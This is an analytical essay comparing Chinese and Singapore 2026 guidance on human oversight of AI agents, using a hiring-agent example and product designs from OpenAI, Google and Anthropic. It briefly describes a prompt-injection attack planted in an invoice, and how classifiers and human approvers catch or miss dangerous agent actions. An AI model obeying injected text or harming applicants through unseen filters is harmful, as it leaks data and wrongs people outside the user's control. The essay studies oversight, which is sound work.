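The Brazilian drivers and Henan depositors could each point to one event, such as a blocked account or a red code. The work of an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out steps on someone's behalf, may include no such event. If an employer asks an agent to fill a vacancy, the agent chooses where to advertise, which applications to open, and how to summarise and order them. It could make 300 choices before the employer sees a candidate's name, and approving them all at 20 seconds each would take her 100 minutes. If she approves only the final shortlist, she may never learn that the agent dropped everyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history.

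Rules on automated decisions assume that someone can identify the decision. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court identified it as the credit score, a number that a bank requests and records. The decision may be harder to identify when an AI agent screens job applicants, because the step that harms an applicant may be a filter that the agent used once.

An agent often affects someone other than the person who controls it. If an agent pays the wrong electricity bill, its user loses the money, so letting her approve payments protects her. But if an employer's agent rejects a job applicant, the applicant has no control over the agent and may not know it exists.

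China and Singapore both issued documents on AI agents in 2026. The documents address the number of choices agents make much better than they address the people outside the user's control.

### China's three classes of decision

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued Implementation Opinions on AI agents. Most of the 38 items promote the technology, and they include 19 suggested uses, from scientific research to court work. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official listed the risks as privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over an agent's behaviour.

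Item 6, on control, calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone (full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, 2026). Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. The agent must stay within what the user has authorised.

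The item does not assign specific actions to classes. It also leaves open whether authorisation means approving each action or giving a standing permission, such as "pay any bill under 500 yuan". Standing permissions make agents useful, but a user who grants twenty of them while installing an app may not remember what she allowed.

The user's final say is hard to apply to an action that the agent takes alone. She can't recall a payment that has reached a fraudster the way she can discard a draft. Her final say has no effect after an irreversible action, so item 6 is sensibly read as requiring her to authorise such actions in advance, although it does not state this explicitly.

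### The legal force of the Opinions

The Opinions are a policy document and do not create enforceable obligations. They contain no penalties, effective date or complaints procedure. Under the closing part, the three agencies are to coordinate their work, refine supporting policies and monitor progress.

Translation may add to the confusion. Geopolitechs translates the opening principles with "shall", which suggests a legal duty in English. The bilingual version from Sinocism, a newsletter on China, uses "we will". The Chinese sentences have no subject and no equivalent of "shall", and they read as a list of aims. Xinhua, the state news agency, uses "guidelines" in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

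Large companies still have reasons to follow the Opinions. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports the view of Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, that the Opinions support the government's wider "AI+" programme and give public bodies, state-owned enterprises and major platforms rules for pilots and rollouts. The same regulators also supervise those platforms under binding laws. Wang expects legislation to follow, and the State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on AI laws.

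Standards could give the three classes more force. The agencies plan a standards system for agents that covers security, quality and certification, and they support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Finance and recruitment are not on that list. Asked about next steps, the Cyberspace Administration's official promised supporting policies but gave no timetable. Until a standard specifies which actions belong in each class, each company can decide for itself.

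The Opinions also propose stricter treatment for "sensitive sectors and key industries". In these sectors, the Cyberspace Administration and the sector's regulator would decide which uses to permit, and could require filing, testing and product recalls under existing law. For lower-risk fields, such as entertainment and office work, the agencies would rely mainly on companies' self-assessments, reporting and platform rules.

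The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors. Geopolitechs expects much stricter requirements for agents in finance, medicine, government approvals, courts and public security. Recruitment agents could fall into either tier. An agent that sorts job applications resembles office software, which would put it in the lighter tier, but the Opinions base the tiers on potential impact as well as setting, and losing a job opportunity is a serious effect.

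### Singapore's limits and checkpoints

Singapore's guidance is more practical. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January and revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary and addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. According to Mayer Brown's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (2026), Singapore has no legislation specifically on AI, but its data-protection law applies to agents that use personal data.

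Singapore's 2020 grid rates the harm a decision could do. The new framework adds factors about the agent itself, such as which systems it can reach, whether it can change data or only read them, and how freely it can choose its own steps. Under the framework, an organisation should then set limits before the agent starts work, giving it only the tools and data the task requires, making it follow a fixed procedure where possible, and having a way to take it offline. Users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

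Unlike human approval, limits on what an agent can access do not depend on anyone's attention. An agent with no access to the payment system cannot pay the wrong supplier, even if its supervisor is not paying attention. These limits work less well when the task itself is risky. For example, an agent that screens job applicants needs access to their applications.

For actions within those limits, IMDA recommends checkpoints at which a person must approve. It gives four kinds of trigger:

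- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits set by the user, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount

IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every workflow once agents are widely used. It describes four levels of human involvement, ranging from approving every action to only observing and possibly auditing the results later. At one of the middle levels, the agent needs approval only for critical steps, such as payments above a set amount.

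The government has described the guidance in stricter terms. In May 2026 the member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked how the government would ensure accountability for agents that deal with the public, and what would lead it to make the framework enforceable in high-risk sectors. The digital development ministry answered that organisations should not allow "high stakes or irreversible actions" without human review (MDDI, 2026). On enforceability, it promised only to keep monitoring and adjust the framework as necessary.

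Taken literally, the ministry's answer would require a person to review every payment and every email, because IMDA counts both as irreversible. A payment threshold is more workable, but it also needs a limit on total spending. An agent that may pay up to S$50 without approval could make 200 mistaken payments of S$40 and lose S$8,000 without triggering a human review.

### Responsibility and automation bias

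One company may train an agent's model, another provide the platform, a third connect it to a payment service, and the deployer use it. IMDA advises the deployer to divide tasks among its managers, product teams, security staff and users, and to set out its suppliers' obligations in contracts. The May update distinguishes companies that provide the platform from those that build a system or app on it, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

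This allocates tasks but doesn't establish who compensates someone harmed by a mistake. In August 2026 another member of parliament, Cai Yinzhou, asked what standard of care applies to organisations whose agents act without human review of individual decisions. MDDI (2026) repeated that these organisations should have clear oversight roles and controls suited to the risk, but did not state a legal standard. A court could treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company does, but the reply doesn't require it to.

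IMDA warns that automation bias becomes a bigger concern as agents improve. It recommends training supervisors to spot common failures, auditing their approvals, and using automated monitoring alongside human review. IMDA's May version adds a recommendation to track how often supervisors override the agent and how quickly they respond.

Response times make override rates more informative, because a manager who approves 40 rejections in 20 seconds has not read 40 applications. A long response time is much weaker evidence that the manager read the applications, since the manager may have been doing something else.

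IMDA also advises keeping approval requests short and clear. That is good advice for a payment, where the manager needs little more than the amount, the recipient and the reason, but it is riskier for a job application. A request to reject someone for "insufficient experience" is easy to read, but it doesn't show the manager that the agent overlooked four years of relevant work listed under an unfamiliar job title.

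### What the case studies cover

The May update includes more than ten case studies. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026) describes several of them. Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, built an agent for internal IT requests and sorted its work into three tiers. The agent resets passwords by itself, and the company regularly audits these actions. For requests of moderate severity, it proposes a fix and waits for a person to approve it. It cannot change anyone's access permissions at all. These tiers closely resemble China's three classes, except that Dayos has assigned specific tasks to them.

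Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks by default before it edits files, runs commands, makes network requests or uses external tools. It explains complex commands in plain English. Users can approve some commands in advance, but the agent must still ask if its monitoring flags one as suspicious. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, at first let only its own staff use its coding agents, and only on low-risk systems without external tools. It used that period to build central logging and reduce the mental effort of approving actions.

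These examples show that companies can put limits and checkpoints into working products. They are weaker evidence that the checkpoints catch mistakes, because IMDA had asked for examples of good practice and Rajah & Tann's account gives no error rates. In most of the examples, the organisation using the agent would also suffer if it failed. A bad command in CodeBuddy damages the user's own software first, so both Tencent and the user have good reason to prevent it.

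Workday uses a Recruiter Agent to help screen and evaluate candidates. The interface identified the agent as AI and displayed its reasoning so that users could review the results responsibly. This should help a recruiter catch mistakes. Rajah & Tann describes safeguards for the agent's users but does not mention telling candidates why the agent ranked them low or letting them respond.

### Sorting one agent's actions

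Suppose the owner of a small hotel connects an agent to her email, bank account, files and job applications. China's and Singapore's documents lead to similar answers for most of this agent's work, although the University of Hong Kong page *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts China's top-down approach with Singapore's bottom-up one. The Chinese column below is an interpretation, because the Opinions don't assign actions to the three classes.

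| The agent's action | China's Opinions | Singapore's framework | Who mainly suffers from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | Agent alone, within the access she has authorised | No approval, but limited access to sensitive data | The owner and the people who write to her |
| Drafting a reply | Agent alone | No approval until it sends the reply | Nobody, until it sends the reply |
| Paying a bill | Her authorisation | Approval, perhaps only above a set amount | The owner |
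| Deleting files | Her authorisation, or her decision alone if there is no copy | Approval if the deletion is permanent | The owner |
| Rejecting a job applicant | Unclear, though the effect on the applicant favours leaving it to her | Approval, if she treats it as high-stakes; sending the rejection is a checkpoint anyway | The applicant |

Reading mail exposes an agent to whatever strangers send, even though reading changes nothing. An attacker could hide text in an invoice telling the agent to forward the hotel's guest list. IMDA calls this prompt injection and advises organisations to trace how untrusted data can move through a system. A checkpoint before the agent sends anything would give the owner a chance to stop the leak.

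Designers can often make an action reversible with a small change, so the owner gets one less request that they would approve without reading. If "deleting" a file means moving it to a folder for 30 days, the owner can reverse a mistake and the agent hardly needs to ask. The same goes for a reply that is sent after a ten-minute delay.

Such a delay does not solve the job applicant's problem. The owner could reverse the rejection at any time before she fills the post, but she has no reason to unless she learns of the mistake. The applicant is the person most likely to notice it, and neither document gives the applicant a way to make the owner reconsider.

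### The applicant who is not the user

In the rejected applicant's case, the "user" in China's item 6 is the hotel owner, who has the right to know what the agent did and has the final say. An agent can do everything the owner wants and still treat the applicant unfairly. For example, if she tells it to prefer people who live nearby, it stays within her authorisation when it rejects a better candidate from across the city.

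The Opinions give some protection to people other than the agent's owner. Item 6 applies only within the limits of law and social morality, so the owner cannot authorise illegal discrimination. The agencies also want to prevent privacy violations and "algorithmic exploitation", but these are aims for regulators and developers, and an applicant cannot invoke them.

In Singapore, IMDA names biased hiring decisions as one of the harms agents can cause. It advises organisations to tell people when they are interacting with an agent, and to give them a human contact in case they are dissatisfied with a decision. This advice probably covers an applicant who answers an agent's questions in a chat window, but not one who emails a CV that the agent ranks in the background. The second applicant may not get a human contact, even if the same software rejected both.

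Both documents can be defended as rules for controlling agents that leave other laws to protect the people affected by decisions. This is reasonable in China, where an applicant can still use Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law to refuse a decision made only by software. Singapore has no equivalent right, so the defence fails there for anyone the framework's advice on contacts does not cover.

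Even in China the two sets of rules can work against each other. If the hotel's agent rejects the applicant on its own, Article 24 plainly applies. But if the owner follows the spirit of item 6 and approves a batch of 40 rejections with one click, she can argue that software did not make the decision alone. Her approval gives her more control over the agent, but it may take away the applicant's right to refuse the decision, even though she read none of the applications.

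Records of what agents do could help close the gap. China's agencies propose verifiable, traceable records of agents' behaviour in key settings, and IMDA recommends logging agents' actions and decisions. The owner may not know that the agent filtered out everyone with a break in their work history, but a log could show it. A person reviewing the rejection would then know which of the 300 choices to question. The applicant would first need a right to be told that an agent took part and to have someone read the application again.

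## Whether different national rules change how global agents are built

The company that makes the hotel owner's agent may also sell it in São Paulo, Seoul and Mumbai, where the law gives rejected job applicants different rights. The company could respond to these differences in three ways.

The developer of a global agent could build one product to the strictest rule. If one large market required a person to read each application before the agent rejected it, the agent would include that step for hotels everywhere. This is known as the "Brussels effect", after *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012), which describes the EU's power to spread its rules abroad without other countries' cooperation.

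The maker could instead sell regional versions and include the extra step for the hotel in Seoul but not the one in Mumbai. It could also keep the agent out of South Korea.

A third possibility is that the maker sells the same product everywhere and adds oversight features mostly for reasons other than these laws. Hotels in every country would see the same requests for approval, which the maker had added to prevent fraud or expensive mistakes.

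Identical prompts in Seoul and Mumbai would fit both the Brussels effect and the third hypothesis. Timing is more informative, because if a strict rule caused the feature, makers should add it around the time the rule is introduced. Makers with no customers where the rule applies should also be less likely to have it.

### What a Brussels effect needs

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, explains that the Brussels effect can work through legislatures, which copy EU law, or through companies, which apply EU standards to their products everywhere. Only the second route changes a product directly. Legislatures that copy EU law can also leave out human review. Crum gives Brazil's data-protection law as an example of European influence, but Brazil removed the human reviewer from it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes India's Act as borrowing European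 terms, such as purpose and consent, even where it does not borrow the structure.

Companies will apply one country's strict rules everywhere only if its market is too valuable to leave, its regulator can and will enforce those rules, and separate versions would cost more than a single one.

No country in this comparison clearly meets the first two conditions for the American agent makers. These companies do not offer their agents in mainland China, so Chinese rules mainly pressure Chinese companies. India is a huge market but gives applicants no right to a review. Brazilian courts apply the right to review, but an employer can argue that software may carry it out. South Korea's AI Basic Act is stricter, but its largest fine is trivial for a big developer. Singapore's framework is voluntary. The EU is the strongest candidate, but the human oversight article of its AI Act does not apply until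 December 2027, so it can explain the design of a 2026 product only if the maker acted early.

These laws are also less likely to produce a Brussels effect because they often don't bind the companies that build agents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22 per cent of the provisions it mapped were in binding law. Where duties applied, they fell on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms rather than on the companies that build models. The study covers risks from general-purpose models, not the review of individual decisions, but most of the laws compared here also hold the employer responsible for a rejection. The agent's maker then has to add a review feature only if employers ask for one.

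The cost of building separate agents for different countries is disputed. Schwab and colleagues report Christoph's argument that companies can easily split AI compliance by market, because the expensive model stays the same and only the documents around it change. They also report Iradukunda's reply that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for safety measures in the model itself, which would be costly to customise. Christoph's argument fits a confirmation prompt better, since a company can switch it on or off by country. Iradukunda's would apply if a law required makers to train agents differently, for example to recognise when a decision affects someone other than the user.

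Predictions of a Brussels effect for AI began before the EU's AI Act was passed. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) was based on the Commission's first draft and said the rules could spread in part. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes the Act's requirements as spreading when firms adopt the strictest rule that applies to them. Crum thought in 2025 that it was too soon to test this, and an article in the Network Law Review also left the question to future evidence. Products already on sale offer some early clues.

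### Confirmation prompts and takeover

ChatGPT's browser agent runs on a remote computer and can keep working after users close their own computers. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent is designed to ask users before any action that would be hard to reverse or would create a financial, legal or other commitment, such as a payment. Users can also take over the browser. OpenAI lists phishing, prompt injection and unintended actions among the risks, and does not mention any country's law.

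OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings for email and other connected apps, ranging from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". People with personal accounts can sometimes permanently approve future actions from a prompt, but employees in a workspace their employer manages can't. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that actions that change data need human approval by default, though whoever sets up the agent can alter this.

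Google's browser agent may hand control back to the user to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that the agent is also meant to request confirmation before it sends a message or submits a form. A hotel owner who used it to email 40 rejections should therefore see a confirmation request, which would help protect her from sending the wrong message but do little for the applicants.

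Google describes these confirmations as one layer of its defence against attackers, and elsewhere as "added control" for the user. Limiting its liability may be another motive, although Google doesn't say so. Google tells users on its help page that they are responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases, and a record that the user clicked "confirm" would help it argue this in a dispute.

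Other makers use similar designs. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes a French agent that lets the user continue, always allow the function for that session, or decline. Tencent's CodeBuddy also asks for approval by default. Makers in three legal systems have reached much the same design, which favours the third hypothesis. The Chinese example is the weakest evidence because it comes from a case study for Singapore's IMDA, and Tencent's customers in China may see something different.

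### Anthropic's move away from step-by-step approval

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval before every file change and command. That made it hard to start a large task and walk away, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that users stopped paying close attention to what they approved.

In auto mode, a separate automated check called a classifier blocks any of the agent's actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for new sessions on individual and team plans in August. In October the company said most of its Claude apps would follow. Administrators can choose another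 mode for their organisation or turn auto mode off.

Users had been approving 97 per cent of requests. To see what they missed, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and put one dangerous command into each tester's session. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the classifier caught 89 per cent. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have been barely better than the classifier alone. Testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

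Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial test setting, but people who chose auto mode may have given the agent different work.

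The change is good evidence that safety and productivity can shape an agent's design without pressure from these laws, since Anthropic gave those two reasons and named no law. It reduced human approval in the same year that South Korea's oversight duties took effect and China and Singapore published their documents on agents. But it did not have to go against any of them, because they mainly cover serious or sensitive uses and none requires a person to approve every coding command. The example is weaker evidence about agents that make decisions about people.

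### Regional availability

Agents do differ by region, mainly in where and when they are available. In 2025 OpenAI offered its first browser agent, Operator, in Brazil, India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom before the EU. MSPoweruser's *ChatGPT's Operator, its new AI agent, is yet to launch in Europe* attributes the delay to regulation. In April 2026 OpenAI released a tool that operates desktop apps and said it would reach EU and UK users later, as Help Net Security's *Codex can now operate between apps. Where are the boundaries?* reports. When OpenAI released the tool there in June, it left a related memory feature off by default in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland (*Now in Europe*).

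The memory setting shows how easily a company can vary a default by region, but it concerns the use of personal data, not whether a person checks the agent's work.

Gemini Spark, Google's background agent, allows a rough test of whether laws on human review explain these gaps. *What's new for Gemini Spark* (Google, 2026) lists the places excluded from the June rollout: Australia, Canada, the EEA, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Nigeria, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The list includes India and Japan, which give people no general right to human review, but not Brazil, which has a binding one.

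By July only the EEA, Nigeria, Switzerland and the United Kingdom still lacked Gemini Spark, according to PPC Land's *Gemini Spark blocks EU and UK users as Google adds 160 countries*. This shorter list fits a legal explanation better, because the EU, Nigeria and the United Kingdom all give people a right to human intervention. But Kenyans can demand a new decision that is not solely automated, and Google never listed Kenya as an exception. Spark also reads people's email and uses their saved logins, which raises other privacy law questions. The Next Web's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026) reported in September that Google had given no reason for Spark's absence from Europe.

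| Company | Reason it gives for its oversight features | Possible sign of a liability motive | Possible sign of a response to regional law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Phishing, prompt injection, unintended actions | Asks before legal and financial commitments | Later release in Europe; memory off by default there |
| Anthropic | Safety and productivity | None in its announcement | None in its announcement |
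| Google | Attackers, mistakes and user control | Tells users they are responsible for the agent's actions | Leaves out some regions without explanation |

Companies write help pages for customers and would rarely mention that lawyers had asked for a prompt, so the fact that these pages don't mention law is weak evidence that law played no part.

Liability under general law also puts pressure on companies, separately from rules on automated decisions. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that published incidents make harm from agents foreseeable, so a responsible director could not deploy an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. They are promoting their own system for registering and controlling agents, but the argument does not depend on it. The argument would give a company the same reason to build an off switch in Singapore,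 where guidance is voluntary, as in South Korea.

More specific laws can have a clearer effect. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why people keep a role alongside AI. Customers may buy less insurance when AI leads the sale, the AI may not be good enough, or the law may require a person, as it does for signing off a statutory audit. These examples are illustrative, but an agent for Indian auditors needs a step where a person signs off the audit.

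### Standards, customers and the missing evidence

International standards could make products more alike even if no single country's law prevails. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes two from the standards bodies ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the policies, procedures and accountable people through which a company governs its AI, and outside auditors can certify that the company meets it. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how a system affects people, but companies cannot be certified against it.

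A certificate may help a company win contracts, but it covers how the company manages AI and does not guarantee that a rejected applicant can reach a reviewer. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* also warns that certification under ISO/IEC 42001 does not amount to compliance with the EU's AI Act.

Business customers would want to control agents to protect their own data, even if applicants had no rights. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes*, since May 2026 administrators have been able to see what their organisation's ChatGPT agents do, and the people who build those agents can limit the agents' actions in each app. Google Cloud similarly promotes its browser to employers as a place where staff already work under company access policies. Public tenders that required a route to a human reviewer would be better evidence that laws influence how agents are built, but the companies'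 documents do not cite any.

Lobbying provides little more evidence. The trade association CCIA's 2025 submission to South Korea's science ministry was about which companies must comply, and it does not show that any member had redesigned a product or planned to.

There is therefore no direct evidence that any of these laws caused a company to add or remove an oversight feature in an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) leaves to future research a comparison of what one provider must build in each jurisdiction. The EU's December 2027 deadline for listed uses, including recruitment, will help test the three hypotheses. If makers of hiring agents add a way for recruiters to override rejections around that date and offer it worldwide, the evidence for the Brussels effect will be much stronger. If they add it only in Europe, they will have built a regional version. If most had it years earlier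 for other reasons, the law probably changed little.

### One hiring agent in five countries

Suppose a company sells a hiring agent to employers in Brazil, China, South Korea, India and Singapore. The agent reads applications, ranks them and sends rejections without anyone checking them. It rejects a woman because of a two-year gap in her work history.

| Feature | Brazil | China | South Korea | India | Singapore |
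|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the agent's steps | No rule specific to decisions | Proposed for key settings | Supplier of high-impact AI must document its supervision | No rule specific to decisions | Recommended |
| Explanation | Required on request, subject to trade secrets | Required on request if the influence is major | Required on request | Recommended in general terms | Recommended |
| Route to a reviewer | Required, but perhaps not a human one | Unclear after a refusal | Required; a human only after a valid refusal | Complaints channel recommended; grievances about data from May 2027 | Recommended |
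| Power to reverse the result | Implied by "review" | Unclear after a refusal | Employer must stop applying the decision or reprocess it after a valid refusal | Override recommended | Recommended |

None of these features is compulsory in all five countries, but together they make a sensible product. For example, the log might show that the agent filtered out everyone with an employment gap of more than a year. An applicant learns this from the explanation and replies that she was caring for her father. A recruiter reads her reply alongside her application and the log, and can put her back on the shortlist before the job is filled.

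The maker could build this version to the strictest rule on each point. It would provide a human reviewer, which Brazil does not require, and use South Korea's basic 30-day deadline. It would treat applicants the same whether or not they had consented to automated screening, since consent makes no difference in China. None of this is technically difficult, and the same code would work in every country.

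But the employer, not the maker, supplies the recruiter's time. If an employer rejects 2,000 people a year and 5 per cent object, a recruiter who spends 15 minutes on each objection needs 25 hours. An employer in Singapore could switch the feature off and save those hours without breaking any rule on automated decisions. Another employer could leave it on but tell its recruiter never to change a result. The maker can give every employer the same feature, but whether anyone reads the applicant's reply depends on the employer and the law that applies to it.

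The legal effect of a person clicking to approve an agent's decision also varies by country. An agent that asks a recruiter to approve each batch of rejections before sending them follows IMDA's advice in Singapore, but in China that approval may remove the applicant's right to refuse the decision. In South Korea, probably only a careful review would remove that right, and such a review might also end the vendor's duty to document supervision. The safest design for applicants lets them reach a reviewer even after a recruiter has approved the rejection, which is more than most of these laws require.

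### Whether oversight defeats the purpose of an agent

People use agents so that they don't have to supervise every step. Kyrychenko and colleagues therefore see a "human oversight paradox" in laws that require human control over systems designed to act alone. They quote a concern that human control and such systems may be "fundamentally incompatible".

That conclusion follows only if oversight means approving each step, and none of the five countries requires such approval. Kyrychenko and colleagues say South Korea's Act demands continuous human oversight, but the science ministry's guideline does not require it. Even the EU's Article 14, which they use to illustrate the paradox, requires oversight suited to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

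The objection is right about step-by-step approval. The results from Anthropic's testers suggest that a recruiter who had to approve all 300 of the hiring agent's choices would stop looking carefully well before the end. She could do more good by checking the agent's plan. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them but only 3 per cent of individual requests. Some may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, but people seem to engage more with plans. A recruiter who saw "exclude applicants with a gap of more than a year" in a plan could remove that filter before it affected anyone.

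An automated check like Anthropic's protects job applicants less well. It screens for actions such as deleting data or sending secrets outside the company, and a rejection email does not resemble those. A developer could build a second check for unfair filters, but it might miss the same problems as the first agent.

Review on request avoids most of the conflict with autonomy because it happens after the agent has finished. The agent can sort 2,000 applications overnight, and a recruiter then reads the 100 that people dispute. The review takes some of the employer's time but does not slow the agent. It works less well when the agent's action is hard to undo, for example if the employer has already filled the only vacancy. To avoid this, the employer could hold the job open for a few days after the rejections go out, or have a person read the applications that the agent proposes to reject.
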